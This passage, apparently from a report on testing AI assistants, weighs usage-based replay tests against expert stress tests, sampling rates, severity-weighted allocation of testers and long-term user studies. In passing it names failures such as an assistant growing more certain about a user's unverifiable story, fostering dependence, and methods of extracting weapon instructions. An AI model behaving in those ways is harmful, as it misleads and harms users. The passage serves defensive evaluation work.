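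Developers can test part of this before release by scripting a series of sessions with a simulated user. Li and colleagues suggest varying the order in which the user reveals things, the gaps between sessions and the memory settings. The developer can then measure whether the assistant expresses more certainty over time about a story it can't check. But simulated users can't become dependent, so claims about harm to people must be tested in studies with real users. These studies take weeks or months, and the developer may have replaced the model before they finish. They are mainly useful for identifying which behaviours cause harm, so that the developer can test the next model for them.

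### How to divide the effort

Tests based on real use can estimate how often known failures happen and reveal unexpected ones that are fairly common. A failure that occurs once in 20,000 replies should appear about ten times in a sample of 200,000, which is enough for a rough estimate. For rarer failures that a classifier can recognise, oversampling is a better use of money than a larger random sample. Stress tests can show that a serious failure is possible, even if no user has encountered it yet, but not how often it will happen in real use.

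Usage-based tests take mostly computing time, so a developer could run them automatically before every release and reserve most of its experts' time for stress tests. As in the priority ranking for new uses, severity should count for more than volume when the developer assigns testers. Otherwise, a surge in requests for travel advice could take testers away from biological weapons, even though the danger from those weapons hadn't changed.

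Replay can't cover new abilities, so these need stress tests before a limited release. The developer should also pay for studies that follow volunteers over several months if people use the product for companionship or regular personal advice, though a tool that only converts file formats hardly needs them.

Each kind of test can also improve the other. When experts find a new failure, the developer can write a grader for it and search real conversations for similar cases. If a million conversations contain none, the developer can probably delay fixing a harmless oddity, but not a method for getting weapon instructions, because an attacker needs to find it only once.
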